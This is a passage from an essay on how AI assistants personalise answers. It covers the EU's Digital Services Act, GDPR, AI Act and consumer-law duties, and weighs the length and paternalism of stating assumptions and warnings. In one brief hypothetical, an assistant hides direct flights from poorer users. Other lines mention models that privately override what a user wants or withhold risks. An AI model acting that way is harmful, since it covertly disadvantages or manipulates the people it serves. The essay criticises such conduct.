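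Comparing personalised and unpersonalised answers is harder with a chatbot, because its answers also vary by chance, though the software could repeat the question in each mode. The unpersonalised answer isn't a neutral standard either, since a default answer suits some people better than others. For example, it may give worse advice to someone with an allergy. The unpersonalised mode is therefore most useful for questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's profile, such as what effects a policy has.

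### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people already have a right to an unpersonalised option on very large online platforms and search engines. These services must offer at least one version of each recommender system (software that suggests or ranks information) that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. The duty applies to services that average at least 45 million users a month in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them as very large.

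These definitions don't fit chatbots well. An online platform stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, whereas a chatbot writes a private reply. A chatbot that searches the web comes closer, because the Act's definition of a search engine covers results in any format. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But even for a designated search service, the duty most clearly covers how the system chooses and ranks web pages. It is much less clear whether the duty covers what the model writes about them.

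Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask to see the personal data that a company holds about them, correct it and often make the company delete it. These rights cover stored guesses as well as facts that users supplied. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as sensitive, and companies need a special justification to process such data. A company whose chatbot guesses a user's orientation to recommend a dating app may therefore need one. The rights to see, correct and delete data are hard to use against a guess that exists only in the model's internal numbers for the few seconds it takes to write an answer, because nothing is left for the user to inspect.

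Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that hid direct flights from poorer users would probably not do enough harm to violate this ban.

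EU consumer law is more specific about prices, and requires traders to tell buyers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. None of these laws requires an assistant to tell a user that it has personalised a piece of advice, although bad advice can harm someone more than a high price.

### Added length and paternalism

An assistant needs to state an assumption only when a different fact would change what the user should do. If every reply listed its assumptions, sources and settings, people would soon stop reading the list and miss the one line that mattered. A single assumption can fit even in a short answer, since a 12-word sentence takes only about five seconds to hear. As with layered answers, the rest of the explanation can wait until the user asks, unless it would reverse the advice.

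The other objection is that an assistant that insists on warnings treats adults like children. Both companies share this worry. An earlier version of the Spec by OpenAI (2025) made many defaults easy to override, partly to avoid paternalism. The new version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing.

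A warning leaves the decision with the user. Once the cook has read that a photograph can't rule out a death cap, they can still eat the mushroom, knowing the risk. Withholding the fact because they prefer cheerful answers would be more disrespectful than warning them, since it would make the choice for them. The objection is stronger against repetition. If the cook has read the warning and asks the assistant to stop repeating it, the assistant should stop, because another warning would tell them nothing new. It should warn them again if the facts change or if guests might eat the mushroom too.

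Users may also ask not to be told something. A patient might ask how a cancer treatment works and say they don't want to hear their chances of survival. The rule for omissions would normally require the assistant to include those chances, since they could affect what the patient does. Here the assistant can leave them out, because the patient knows they are missing and can ask for them at any time. If the patient later compared answers with someone who had asked for the figures, the patient's request would explain the difference. But the assistant may not offer a more hopeful figure instead. If a decision depends on the odds, such as whether to accept a painful treatment that is unlikely to work, the assistant should say so and ask whether the patient still prefers not to hear them.
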